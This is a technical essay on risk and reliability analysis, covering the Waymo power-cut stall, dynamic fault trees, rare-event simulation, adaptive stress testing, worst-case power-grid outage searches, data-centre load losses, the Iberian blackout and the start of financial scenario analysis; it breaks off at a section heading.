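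An analyst could treat the power cut as a common-cause failure and use a separate probability of late answers for it. That helps, but a static tree uses one fixed number, while the probability depends on how long the overload lasts and what people do in the meantime. In this example, 20% of answers are late in a five-minute overload, 87% in a half-hour one and 97% in a two-hour one. If the company suspends the service and requests fall to 20 a minute, clearing a backlog of 600 takes another half hour.

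### The fix, the critics and the regulators

According to Waymo's filing, staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert, so that the company can react earlier.

Both seem sensible in the illustrative queue. Reducing requests from 60 to 39 a minute would prevent the backlog from growing. Hiring 10% more staff would still leave 480 requests waiting after half an hour. An alert that led the company to suspend the service after five minutes would limit the backlog to about 100.

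With fewer confirmations, cars also cross more dark junctions without a human check. This may increase a risk that the event tree above leaves out, that a car goes when it should have waited. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer. Neither gives figures for how often a remote worker's answer has prevented a wrong crossing, and without those figures we cannot compare the new design with the old one.

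Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The queue supports that distinction, since recognizing dark signals perfectly would not have helped a car that still had to wait for permission. Koopman also wants proof that the company could handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations and for backup staff in a catastrophe.

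Outsiders can't easily judge how many staff that would take. Waymo told the hearing that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News. Cyprus Mail reports a fleet of 2,500 cars, which would mean about one worker for every 36 cars. But the company declined to give the city its ratio of staff to cars or a date for expanding its capacity, and neither its post nor its filing gives the most important figure, the number of requests per minute that night.

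Regulators' main decisions in 2026 did not include a technical explanation of the stoppage. In April, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when local officials declare an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require reports on immobilised vehicles. The 30-second limit is easy to meet on a quiet day, but to meet it during a power cut, a company needs separate staff for the emergency line or a rule that puts those calls first.

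In August the CPUC approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area. Its staff had asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions and accepted the answer, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the San Francisco power cut and objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of the review, partly because safe driving is the DMV's responsibility. The DMV later barred Waymo from freeways for an unrelated reason, incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

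Robotaxis stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, among crowds leaving a fireworks display. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that removing some of the cars took three to four hours because tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic. A label for blacked-out areas does not help with this kind of failure. Defining the top event as "many cars need help at once", instead of "cars stop at dark signals", would have given an analyst reason to consider both the blackout and the fireworks crowds.

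### Dynamic fault trees

Dynamic fault trees extend fault trees to handle some kinds of order and dependence. Besides AND and OR gates, they have a few gates whose output depends on the history of their inputs.

A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a stated order. If Waymo's new alert fails before a surge in requests, nobody reacts in time, but if it fails after warning the staff, the failure is harmless. If the failure and the surge each have a 10% chance of occurring in a year, are independent and are equally likely to come first, an AND gate gives a probability of 1% and a priority-AND gate gives 0.5%.

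A spare gate represents a backup that takes over when the main component fails. While idle, the backup may be less likely to fail, or unable to fail at all. A functional-dependency gate has a trigger that disables several components at once, as the loss of a cellular network would cut off every car that relied on it.

Cut sets are no longer enough to calculate the probability, because the same failures can be harmless in one order and damaging in another. Software therefore usually translates a dynamic tree into a Markov chain, which lists the system's possible states and the rate of each possible move between them. The next move depends only on the present state, so the state must record any past event that affects what happens next. For a priority-AND gate, "the alert failed first" and "the surge came first" are separate states.

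For example, an invented company has two remote-assistance centres, each of which breaks down at a rate of 0.1 a year and stays down. They share the requests, and when one breaks down, the other gets all of them and becomes five times as likely to fail. The chain has three states, with two, one or no centres working. Writing p₂, p₁ and p₀ for their probabilities, the equations are

dp₂/dt = −0.2 p₂,

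dp₁/dt = 0.2 p₂ − 0.5 p₁,

dp₀/dt = 0.5 p₁.

The rate 0.2 is twice 0.1, because either centre may fail first, and 0.5 is five times 0.1. Starting with both centres working, the solution after one year is p₀ = 0.040. The same two centres give quite different results in other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Probability that both have failed within a year |
|---|---|
| Both run, and neither affects the other | 0.9% |
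| One is idle until needed and cannot fail before then | 0.5% |
| They share the work, and the survivor is five times as likely to fail | 4.0% |

A static AND gate with independent inputs gives the first figure in every case. That figure is about double the correct value for the idle spare and less than a quarter of it for the overloaded survivor.

A Markov chain can also model the queue of requests, with the number of waiting requests as its state. During the power cut, requests arrive at a rate of 60 a minute and are cleared at 40. A chain for a whole city of cars, signals and staff would be too large to be practical, since each additional component can double the number of states.

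### Confining the expensive part

In most systems, only some components depend on one another. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, use Markov chains or Petri nets for only those components. Petri nets are diagrams that represent a system's changes by moving tokens, and they allow more varied timing than Markov chains. An analyst first groups the basic events so that events in different groups are independent. A small dynamic model of each group gives the probability of every combination of its events. The analyst then converts the fault tree to a binary decision diagram. For each route that ends in failure, the analyst multiplies one probability per group instead of one per event.

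In the example, three components share a load. If two fail, the third can carry all of it but is then more likely to break down. Only these three need a dynamic model, and the other events in the tree keep their ordinary probabilities. When the dependence is between whole branches, such as a main subsystem and its standby, the method replaces each branch with a single equivalent event before modelling the pair.

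They also treat safeguards in an event tree that share components. Once the state of the shared component is known, the safeguards are independent, so an analyst can multiply their probabilities separately for each state and add the results:

P(both fail) = Σ P(first fails given s) × P(second fails given s) × P(s).

The sum runs over the states s of whatever they share. Tolo and Andrews' printed formula omits the last factor, P(s), but without it the probabilities of the four possible outcomes in their example would add up to 4 instead of 1.

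Applied to the robotaxis, the first safeguard is the remote answer, the second is the emergency telephone line, and the shared state is whether the staff are overloaded. Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff are overloaded on 1 evening in 100. On those evenings a car's request gets a late answer with probability 0.87 and a fire crew's call does with probability 0.8. On other evenings both probabilities are 0.01. The probability that both answers are late is then

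0.01 × 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0071.

The overall probability of a late answer is 0.0186 for the car and 0.0179 for the crew. Multiplying them gives 0.00033, which is about 21 times too low for the probability that both are late.

The method keeps the familiar trees, which helps in industries whose regulators expect them. Tolo and Andrews demonstrate how it works on small invented trees, but they do not measure how much computing it saves. The saving should be large when the groups are small, but in a city where traffic delays the tow trucks, stalled cars delay the traffic, and both add to the requests for help, nearly everything may belong to one group.

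### The cost of waiting for rare failures

When the dependent part is too large for a Markov chain, engineers simulate it. A program steps through one evening, drawing random times for signals to fail, moving the cars, queuing their requests and having a limited number of workers answer them. The simulation produces the delays, so engineers don't have to assign them a fixed probability. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the program repeats this with new random draws and counts how often the top event occurs.

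If K of N independent runs end in failure, the estimated failure probability is K/N. When the true probability is p, the standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN), for small p.

For a relative error of 10%, the simulation must produce about 100 failures (pN = 100), which takes N = 100/p runs. The usual 95% interval then extends about 20% either side of the estimate. A failure with a probability of one in a million would require 100 million runs. At one second per run, these would take a single processor about three years, or a thousand processors a little over a day. Each run may take far longer if the simulation includes the car's real perception software.

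Most of this simulation effort goes into evenings when nothing fails. Importance sampling and splitting direct more of it to failures without biasing the final estimate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions artificially common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the real probability of a run x, and Q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Each failure counts not as 1 but as a weight:

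w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by N. It is right on average because a run appears with probability Q(x) and has weight P(x)/Q(x), so its expected contribution is P(x), as in a plain simulation. This requires Q(x) to be above zero for every failed run that can really occur.

The illustrative control room's main cut set shows how much this can save. The short reserve, the inattentive operator and the corrupt weather feed coincide with a probability of 2 in a million, so plain Monte Carlo would need 50 million runs for a 10% error. If the simulation instead gives each event a probability of 0.5, they coincide in one run out of eight. Each of those runs has the weight

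(0.02/0.5) × (0.1/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.000016,

and one-eighth of 0.000016 is 2 in a million, as it should be. The relative error is now √(7/N), so 700 runs are enough.

A poor choice of Q can hide part of the risk. In the control room's other cut set, both forecasting models fail instead of the feed. In the 700 runs above, the models keep their real failure probability of 1 in 100 each, so the chance that any run contains this second combination with a sound feed is below 1%. The estimate will almost always be close to 2.0 in a million instead of the correct 2.2, and the spread of the results won't show that anything is missing. The error is small here only because the second combination is the less likely one.

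The analyst also needs to know P(x) to compute the weights, which is easy for a relay with a recorded failure rate but much harder for a camera image. In practice, an analyst would alter conditions whose frequencies are known, such as the weather or the number of dark signals, and let the simulator produce the images.

### Splitting

Splitting simulates a rare failure through a series of less rare stages. In another invented example, a backlog of 600 requests occurs on one evening in a million. An analyst sets six levels, at 100, 200 and so on up to 600 waiting requests, and an evening that reaches one level has a one in ten chance of reaching the next.

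The program starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach the first level. It saves the complete state of the simulation at that moment in each of those runs, including the position of every car. It then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states with fresh random draws, and about 100 of these reach the second level. After six stages, the estimate is the product of the six fractions:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

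With n runs per stage, the squared relative error of each fraction is 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n. If the six stages are roughly independent, their squared errors add up to 54/n. A relative error of 10% then requires n = 5,400, or 32,400 runs in all. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 3,000 times as many. The reduction is usually smaller in practice, because many later runs branch from the same few early ones and resemble one another.

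Unlike importance sampling, splitting does not change the probabilities in the simulator, so it needs no weights. It works best when warning signs build up gradually, as in a growing queue. If a neural network misreads a single image and the vehicle drives on within a tenth of a second, there is almost no intermediate stage between normal operation and failure at which to set a level. The levels can also steer the simulation away from the worst failures. If the worst evenings begin with a lost cellular connection, which stops requests from arriving, a program that favours long queues will abandon those evenings early.

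### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely simulation run that ends in failure. It suits engineers who want a specific failure to fix more than an estimate of how likely failure is. Researchers introduced it for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, and have since applied it to automated driving.

The tester lists the disturbances that the search may control at each step, such as sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian, and gives each a probability. The system under test reacts with its normal software. The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, x_T that maximises

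P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(x_T)

among all the sequences that end in failure. Here P(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given what has happened before. Programs usually add the logarithms of these probabilities, which has its maximum at the same sequence.

A learning algorithm can search for sequences of disturbances that lead to failure. After each run, it receives a score with a penalty for every improbable disturbance and a large penalty if the run ended without a failure. Reducing the second penalty when a run comes close to failure, for example when a car misses a pedestrian by half a metre, helps the algorithm identify which changes bring it closer to one. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances lead toward failure while remaining as probable as possible. It doesn't need to know how the tested software works, but it does need a simulator that can replay a sequence.

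For the robotaxis, the search might compare two invented ways to produce a backlog of 600 requests. The first is a large power cut (1 in 1,000) in the evening peak (1 in 10) with normal staffing (9 in 10), which has a probability of 9 in 100,000. The second is a small power cut (1 in 100) outside the peak (9 in 10) with half the staff absent (1 in 1,000), which has a probability of 9 in a million. The search should return the first because it is more likely, and the company would learn that normal staffing does not prevent such a backlog.

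The most likely failure path may account for only a small part of the total probability of failure. If one path has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a thousand others have 1 in a million each, the others together account for ten times as much risk as the path the search found. An engineer can fix that path and search again to find another, but stopping after a few rounds may remove little of the total risk. Importance sampling or splitting can estimate what remains, and the paths already found can help to choose Q or the levels.

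Engineers also have to check a failure found in a simulator, because the simulator may be wrong. A simulated pedestrian might walk through a parked car, or the camera model might produce glare that no real lens would. If engineers can reproduce the failure on a test track or find the conditions that led to it in driving records, one example is enough to show that the system can fail that way.

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. After 3,000 plain Monte Carlo runs without a failure, a tester can put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure probability in the simulator. The same bound does not follow from 3,000 runs of an adaptive search, because they are not a random sample and nearly all of them may be variations of one unpromising scenario. Testers can get some reassurance by planting a known fault and checking that the search finds it, or by repeating the search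 from different starting points. If the simulator has few enough states, they can check every sequence, and finding no failure then proves that none exists in the simulator.

Even that proof covers only the disturbances and mechanisms programmed into the simulator. If a simulator answers every confirmation request after ten seconds, no search of it will find a backlog, however many signals go dark.

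## Searching for the worst combination of outages in a power grid

Power grid operators search for dangerous failures all day, using a model of the grid that a computer can solve in moments. Their basic standard is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to keep working after losing any one of them, such as a line, transformer or generator. Control-room software removes each component from the model in turn, calculates how power would flow without it and warns of any overload. The operators then adjust the output of power stations until the grid would survive the loss of any one component.

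The loss of k components at once is an N-k contingency. Operators check a few of these, such as the loss of two lines that hang from the same towers, but they can't check them all. A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, before counting larger combinations. The results also go out of date within minutes as demand, wind and sunshine change. The N-1 rule gives some protection against the loss of a pair, because after one loss the operators rearrange the grid to withstand the next. Rearranging may take half an hour, and it doesn't help if the second component fails before they finish.

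### An attacker and an operator

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, look for the worst combination without testing each one. They imagine an attacker who can destroy a limited number of components and an operator who then adjusts the grid to keep as many customers supplied as possible. If the attacker can destroy k components, the problem is

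max over δ [ min over g, f, θ, s of Σ s_b ], with Σ δ_i ≤ k.

Here δ_i is 1 if the attacker destroys component i and 0 otherwise, and s_b is the load that the operator sheds at location b. The operator also chooses the output g of each generator, the flow f on each line and the phase angle θ at each location, which measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of the others. These choices must obey three conditions:

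- The flow on a line is (1 − δ) × (θ at one end − θ at the other) / x, where x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current.
- At every location, generation plus the net flow in equals demand minus the load shed.
- No line or generator exceeds its capacity.

This version is slightly simplified. The paper also includes the cost of generation and limits the number of people the attacker can use. Disabling an overhead line takes one person, a transformer two, and a substation three.

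Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW). Lines A, B and C connect it to a distant power station, and a local generator can add up to 20 MW. The lines can carry 60, 50 and 40 MW, but they have the same reactance and therefore share the flow equally. The surviving line with the lowest capacity therefore limits how much the others can carry. B and C together can carry only 80 MW, because 90 MW would put 45 MW on C, which can carry only 40.

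| Lines out | Most that the remaining lines can carry (MW) | Load shed (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0 |
| A | 80 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 |
| A and B | 40 | 40 |
| A and C | 50 | 30 |
| B and C | 60 | 20 |

The grid passes the N-1 test, and for k = 2 the worst attack is on A and B.

With three lines, an analyst can fill in the whole table. A real grid requires a solver, and standard solvers do not accept a minimum inside a maximum, so the analyst has to rewrite the formula first. For any fixed attack, the operator's problem is a linear programme. Every linear programme that minimises has a "dual", a second programme that maximises and reaches the same optimal value. Each variable in the dual measures how strongly one constraint affects that value. With A and B out, the variable for C's capacity is 1, because each extra megawatt that C could carry would save a megawatt of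 load. Replacing the operator's problem with its dual leaves a maximum inside a maximum, which is a single maximisation over attacks and dual variables.

The new objective still multiplies attack variables by prices, and integer-programming solvers work best with sums. If a price u lies between 0 and a known ceiling U, a new variable w can replace the product δ × u under four linear conditions:

w ≥ 0, w ≤ Uδ, w ≤ u, w ≥ u − U(1 − δ).

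These constraints force w to equal 0 when δ is 0 and to equal u when δ is 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, and a solver that runs to completion can prove that no attack within the budget is worse than the one it returns. A ceiling U that is too low can exclude the worst attack, and one that is far too high slows the solver.

Salmeron and colleagues left this conversion to future research. Their method assigns each component a value based on the power it carries, picks the most valuable set within the attacker's resources, calculates the damage, updates the values and tries a different set. Unless it tries every possible attack, it may miss the worst one. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, later gave a method for large grids that identifies the worst attack under one assumption, which they checked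 by experiment.

On a standard test grid with 2,850 MW of demand, the 2004 method found two nearly equal options for six attackers. Cutting six lines shed 1,373 MW, and destroying a substation and three lines shed 1,258 MW. But Salmeron and colleagues assumed that a line takes 72 hours to repair and a large substation takes 768, so the second attack deprives customers of more energy in total. When they included repair times in the search, the worst attack hit one line and equipment in two substations, and left 557,712 megawatt-hours of demand unmet. Making both substations invulnerable cut the worst loss they could find by about half.

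### Quicker searches

Line-outage distribution factors offer a much faster check. Each factor gives the share of one line's flow that moves to another line when the first fails. Suppose that the local generator in the example is already running, so the three lines carry 80 MW between them, or 26.7 MW each. If A fails, half of its flow moves to C:

new flow on C = 26.7 + 0.5 × 26.7 = 40 MW.

That is just within C's limit. Software can calculate all the factors for a grid once and then check a single outage with one multiplication and one addition per line. Pairs of outages need a slightly longer formula, because some of A's flow would move to B, which has failed too. An analyst can use the factors to rank contingencies and fully simulate only the worst.

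This screening stops after the first shift in flow. In 2012, Margaret Eppstein and Paul Hines published a search that follows the cascade, in which overloaded lines disconnect and overload others. Their "Random Chemistry" algorithm starts with a large random set of outages that causes a blackout in a simulator. It tries random subsets until one also causes a blackout, then repeats the process on that subset until it can remove no more outages. The remaining set is close to a minimal cut set.

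Suppose one pair among 80 outages causes the cascade. A random half of the set contains both members of the pair about a quarter of the time, so the algorithm needs about four tries to halve the set. Going from 80 to 40, 20, 10 and 5 takes about 17 simulations, and testing the last five one by one takes 5 more. Testing every pair would take 3,160. Eppstein and Hines found that screening by outage factors would have missed many of the dangerous combinations their search identified. The search is not guaranteed to find the worst combination, and its results depend on how the simulator represents a cascade.

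Another weakness of the attacker-defender model is its assumption that the operator always acts in time. In the example, suppose the local generator is idle when A and B fail. C then has to carry 100 MW, although its limit is 40 MW. If protective equipment disconnects C before anyone reacts, the whole city loses power rather than 40% of it. Even the loss of A alone would put 50 MW on C, so this grid satisfies the N-1 rule only if the local generator is already running or starts before C disconnects. *Interdiction Analysis of Electric Grids Combining Cascading Outage and Medium-Term Impacts* (Wang and Baldick, 2014) adds the first seconds and minutes of a cascade to the attack model.

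The standard versions of all three methods use a simplified power flow model that leaves out voltage. Salmeron and colleagues consider this simplification normally acceptable for coarse, long-term studies and list cascades and voltage collapse among the problems for later work.

### Forecasts, surrogates and advice

These checks can use machine learning to forecast demand and wind and solar output, but any forecast can be wrong. In July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, forecast a record peak well but then overestimated demand over the holiday weekend, partly because of the holiday itself and partly because the temperature forecast was wrong (PJM, 2026). Two weeks later, wildfire smoke lowered temperatures and demand. PJM (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 17,707 MW of generation out of service in that period, compared with a seasonal 12,800 MW. Demand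 below the forecast left more generation to spare on those days, which partly offset the outages, but a hotter day than forecast would have left less.

An analyst can add a forecast error to the events the attacker can choose from. Limiting only the number of events is then too crude, because a bad forecast is much more likely than the loss of two lines. If the events are independent, the analyst can instead give each one a weight of ln(1/p), where p is its probability, and cap the total weight at ln(1/q). The attacker can then choose exactly those combinations whose joint probability is at least q.

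Suppose that each line in the example fails on 1 day in 1,000. On 1 day in 100, demand is forecast at 100 MW but reaches 110 MW, and the error is discovered too late to arrange more supply. With q set at 1 in 200,000, the failure of two lines is too improbable to include in the search, but the failure of one line together with the forecast error is not. The worst combination allowed is the forecast error with the failure of line A or B, which sheds 10 MW. This grid would have passed an N-1 check that relied on the forecast.

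A learned model can also replace the power-flow calculation. Such a surrogate learns from thousands of simulated cases to predict the flows after an outage, and its speed allows it to rank far more combinations than the simulator could. Operators then simulate only the combinations it marks as dangerous. The three-line grid shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a developer trains the surrogate on the intact grid and on every single outage, with the local generator running. It learns that each line normally carries 26.7 MW and that each outage elsewhere adds 13.3. This rule fits every training case perfectly, but it fails for pairs:

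| Lines out | Remaining line and its limit (MW) | Predicted flow (MW) | True flow (MW) | Marked as dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, 40 | 53.3 | 80 | Yes |
| A and C | B, 50 | 53.3 | 80 | Yes |
| B and C | A, 60 | 53.3 | 80 | No |

The surrogate has learned to add the effects of separate outages, so it misses the additional harm when outages interact. It rates the combination of B and C as safe, and nobody simulates it. Real surrogates can represent interactions, but training cases with only one outage don't teach them any. Adding pairs to the training data would correct this error, but the surrogate could still miss interactions among three outages.

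If the surrogate marks a harmless pair as dangerous, the simulator soon corrects the error, but no later step catches a dangerous pair that the surrogate has cleared. Operators can therefore also simulate a random sample of the cleared combinations. Even 3,000 safe results, though, would leave a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the share that are dangerous, which is up to 1,000 dangerous combinations in a million. In the example, the surrogate ranked the three pairs correctly and went wrong only at the cut-off, so simulating somewhat further down the list would also have helped.

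Learned models could also advise operators on how to respond to an outage. The attacker-defender model assumes the best possible response, but a learned model's advice may be worse. With A and B out, the city must shed 40 MW. If operators follow advice to shed only 30 MW, C carries 50 MW, which is 10 MW over its limit. If C then disconnects, only the local generator's 20 MW is left, and the loss rises to 80 MW, twice the loss under the best response.

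### When data centres leave together

An N-1 check usually assumes that customers keep trying to draw power when a line fails. But on 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid in the eastern United States after a fault on a single 230-kilovolt line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A lightning arrester failed, and automatic equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one properly within 66 milliseconds.

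The data centres switched themselves to backup power because the voltage had dipped; no utility equipment disconnected them. Many backup systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some sites also count the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the control scheme keeps the site on backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that point about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

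The line's reconnection schedule and the data centres' counting rule were each reasonable alone. Based on NERC's timings, leaving over a minute between rounds of reconnection attempts would have kept the count at two. A search over combinations of line outages would have missed this problem however many outages it allowed, because only one line failed and the search would not have included how the customers' equipment would react. Data centres run AI models among other things, but ordinary control settings caused these ones to disconnect.

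A larger event followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind PJM had experienced. In preliminary findings, Dominion, the local utility, traces the fault to a conductor that pulled free of its fitting, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Again the protection worked properly. A first wave of 2,970 MW of load left the grid, which raised the voltage. A second wave of 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later, which PJM attributes to the high voltage. The grid returned to balance within nine minutes and suffered no significant harm.

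Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. He says companies copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody coordinated them with the utilities' reconnection schedules. He wants data centres to drop the counting schemes and utilities to publish the schedules. NERC's account of 2024 supports him, but the second wave of 2026 seems to fit Bernabeu's complaint better, because a rise in voltage triggered it.

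In the meantime, planners need an assumption for sites whose settings are in doubt. According to Savalia, the Texas grid operator tells them to assume that such a site disconnects if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected. The dips of 2024 went to 40% or lower and lasted at least 42 milliseconds, so a planner using this rule would expect every such site to disconnect at the first dip. That is suitably cautious about the size of the loss, but under this assumption planners would see no benefit from changing the reconnection schedule, which is a cheap remedy.

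NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that NERC issued an alert in May 2026 with seven actions that grid companies must take on large loads. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. According to PJM, the first set of standards will not specify which voltage disturbances a data centre must ride out. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

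### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, presents the findings of a 49-member panel. The panel found no single root cause and drew a tree of interacting factors involving voltage control, protection settings and operating rules. The simplified version of the tree does not include machine learning.

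Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs, which raises the voltage. The panel's main factors were these:

| Factor | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 in Portugal | Little margin before generators disconnected |
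| Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output | They absorbed less when their output fell, even if the voltage was high |
| Conventional generators did not control the voltage effectively | Less help in holding the voltage down |
| Measures to calm earlier oscillations reduced the flow on some lines | Higher voltage |
| Staff had to switch shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, by hand | Only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32 |
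| Many generators' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs | Disconnections that made the voltage rise further |

Meyer-Tien adds in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that the rules let generators disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. These thresholds were at most 5 kV above the permitted voltage.

The first of three major losses was 355 MW in Granada, at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The sequence took 24 seconds, though Digital Substation puts the cascade at about 90 seconds, apparently by starting from smaller losses earlier in the same minute. Automatic load shedding began but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers reduces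 the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. An ordinary fault tree cannot contain such a loop. A small change in how much each disconnection raises the voltage can greatly change the outcome. In an invented example, ten groups of generators are set to disconnect at 435 kV, 435.5 kV and so on up to 439.5 kV, and a disturbance brings the voltage to 435 kV. If each group's disconnection raises the voltage by 0.4 kV, only the first group disconnects, but if the rise is 0.6 kV, all ten do. After the first group disconnects, the voltage is 435.4 kV in one case and 435.6 kV in the other, so an analysis that stopped there would show almost no difference between them.

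The simplified search methods would have done badly here. The three losses came to 2,010 MW, less than the sudden 3,000 MW loss that continental Europe keeps reserves to cover. In a power flow calculation that leaves out voltage, the lightly loaded lines would also have made the grid look safe. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain Portugal blackout* notes the panel's finding that the blackout happened on a typical spring day, with solar output similar to the days before. A surrogate model trained on past operation would have had no overvoltage blackout to learn from, and little in the day's weather or solar output would have marked it as unusual.

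The panel's reconstruction is incomplete. The full report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), says that plant owners had no fault recordings for some of the generators that disconnected before the blackout, so the panel could not establish why they disconnected. Many clocks were not synchronised closely enough to settle the order of events, and some losses may be missing from the list. The tree shows which factors contributed, but it does not by itself show which smaller combinations would have been enough to cause the collapse. To find the minimal cut sets, an analyst would have to remove the factors from a simulation one at a time, for example by connecting all the shunt reactors, and see whether the collapse still happens.

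Earlier checks could probably have caught some of these combinations without searching through millions of outages. The voltage limit and the permitted disconnection voltages were both in the rules, and comparing them would have shown that one disturbance near the limit could disconnect several plants. Operating at a fixed ratio of reactive power to output was also a known practice, and a simulation that included voltage could have combined it with a sudden fall in solar output and with reactors that take minutes to switch.

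The faulty protection settings were much harder to find from a control room. A simulation based on the official requirements would have kept those plants connected when the real ones disconnected. The same applies to household solar panels and other generators below 1 MW, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose. Finding these weaknesses in advance would have required testing the equipment or collecting its actual settings, then rerunning the search with the corrected model.

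## Scenario analysis and reverse stress tests in finance

A grid operator can calculate what happens when two lines fail because electric current follows known equations, but no comparable equations describe how banks and funds react to one another. Nor does anyone have a defensible estimate of how often many AI trading programs will sell the same shares at once. Financial analysts therefore often set probabilities aside and use scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of conditions that could occur, to test whether a bank would survive them. For example, LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports that the Bank warned in July 2026 that a fall in the shares of AI companies could reduce UK output by as much as 2.2 percentage points. A bank can check whether it could absorb the loan losses from a slump of that size without knowing how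 likely the slump is.

Such a test can miss a danger because nobody wrote a scenario that included it. Several methods make choosing scenarios more systematic.

### Ruling out impossible combinations

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, builds scenarios from a table. The analyst lists the factors that matter and a few possible states of each. Six factors with four states each give 4⁶ = 4,096 configurations, which is too many to read through. But most impossible configurations contain two states that exclude each other, so the analyst can check pairs of states instead. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of states:

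15 × 16 = 240 checks.

At a minute each, checking these pairs takes four hours, while checking the full list of configurations would take 68. Each pair the analyst rules out removes 4⁴ = 256 configurations, one for each combination of the other four factors' states.

An illustrative table for a market sell-off has three factors with two states each:

| Factor | States |
|---|---|
| Who places the sell orders | Staff, or AI agents |
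| How long the selling takes | Days, or seconds |
| The supplier of the agents' model | Working, or offline |

This gives 8 configurations and 12 pairs of states. The analyst can rule out two pairs, because staff cannot place that many orders within seconds and the agents cannot trade while their model is offline. Four scenarios remain. In two, staff sell over days, with the supplier either working or offline. In the other two, the supplier is working and agents sell either over days or within seconds.

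None of the four scenarios combines "seconds" with "offline", although the analyst allowed that pair. The analyst was thinking of older trading programs, which follow fixed rules and could still sell within seconds during an outage, but the table has no state for them. Adding "rule-based programs" to the first factor produces four more scenarios. In one, these programs sell within seconds while the AI agents that might have bought are offline.

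An analyst should rule out a pair of states only if they cannot occur together. If a supplier failure during a market crash were ruled out because it seemed unlikely, the analysis would lose the kind of coincidence that causes compound failures. Pairwise checks also miss conflicts among three states. For example, a fund's cash might cover any two of three payments but not all three.

### Self-consistent scenarios

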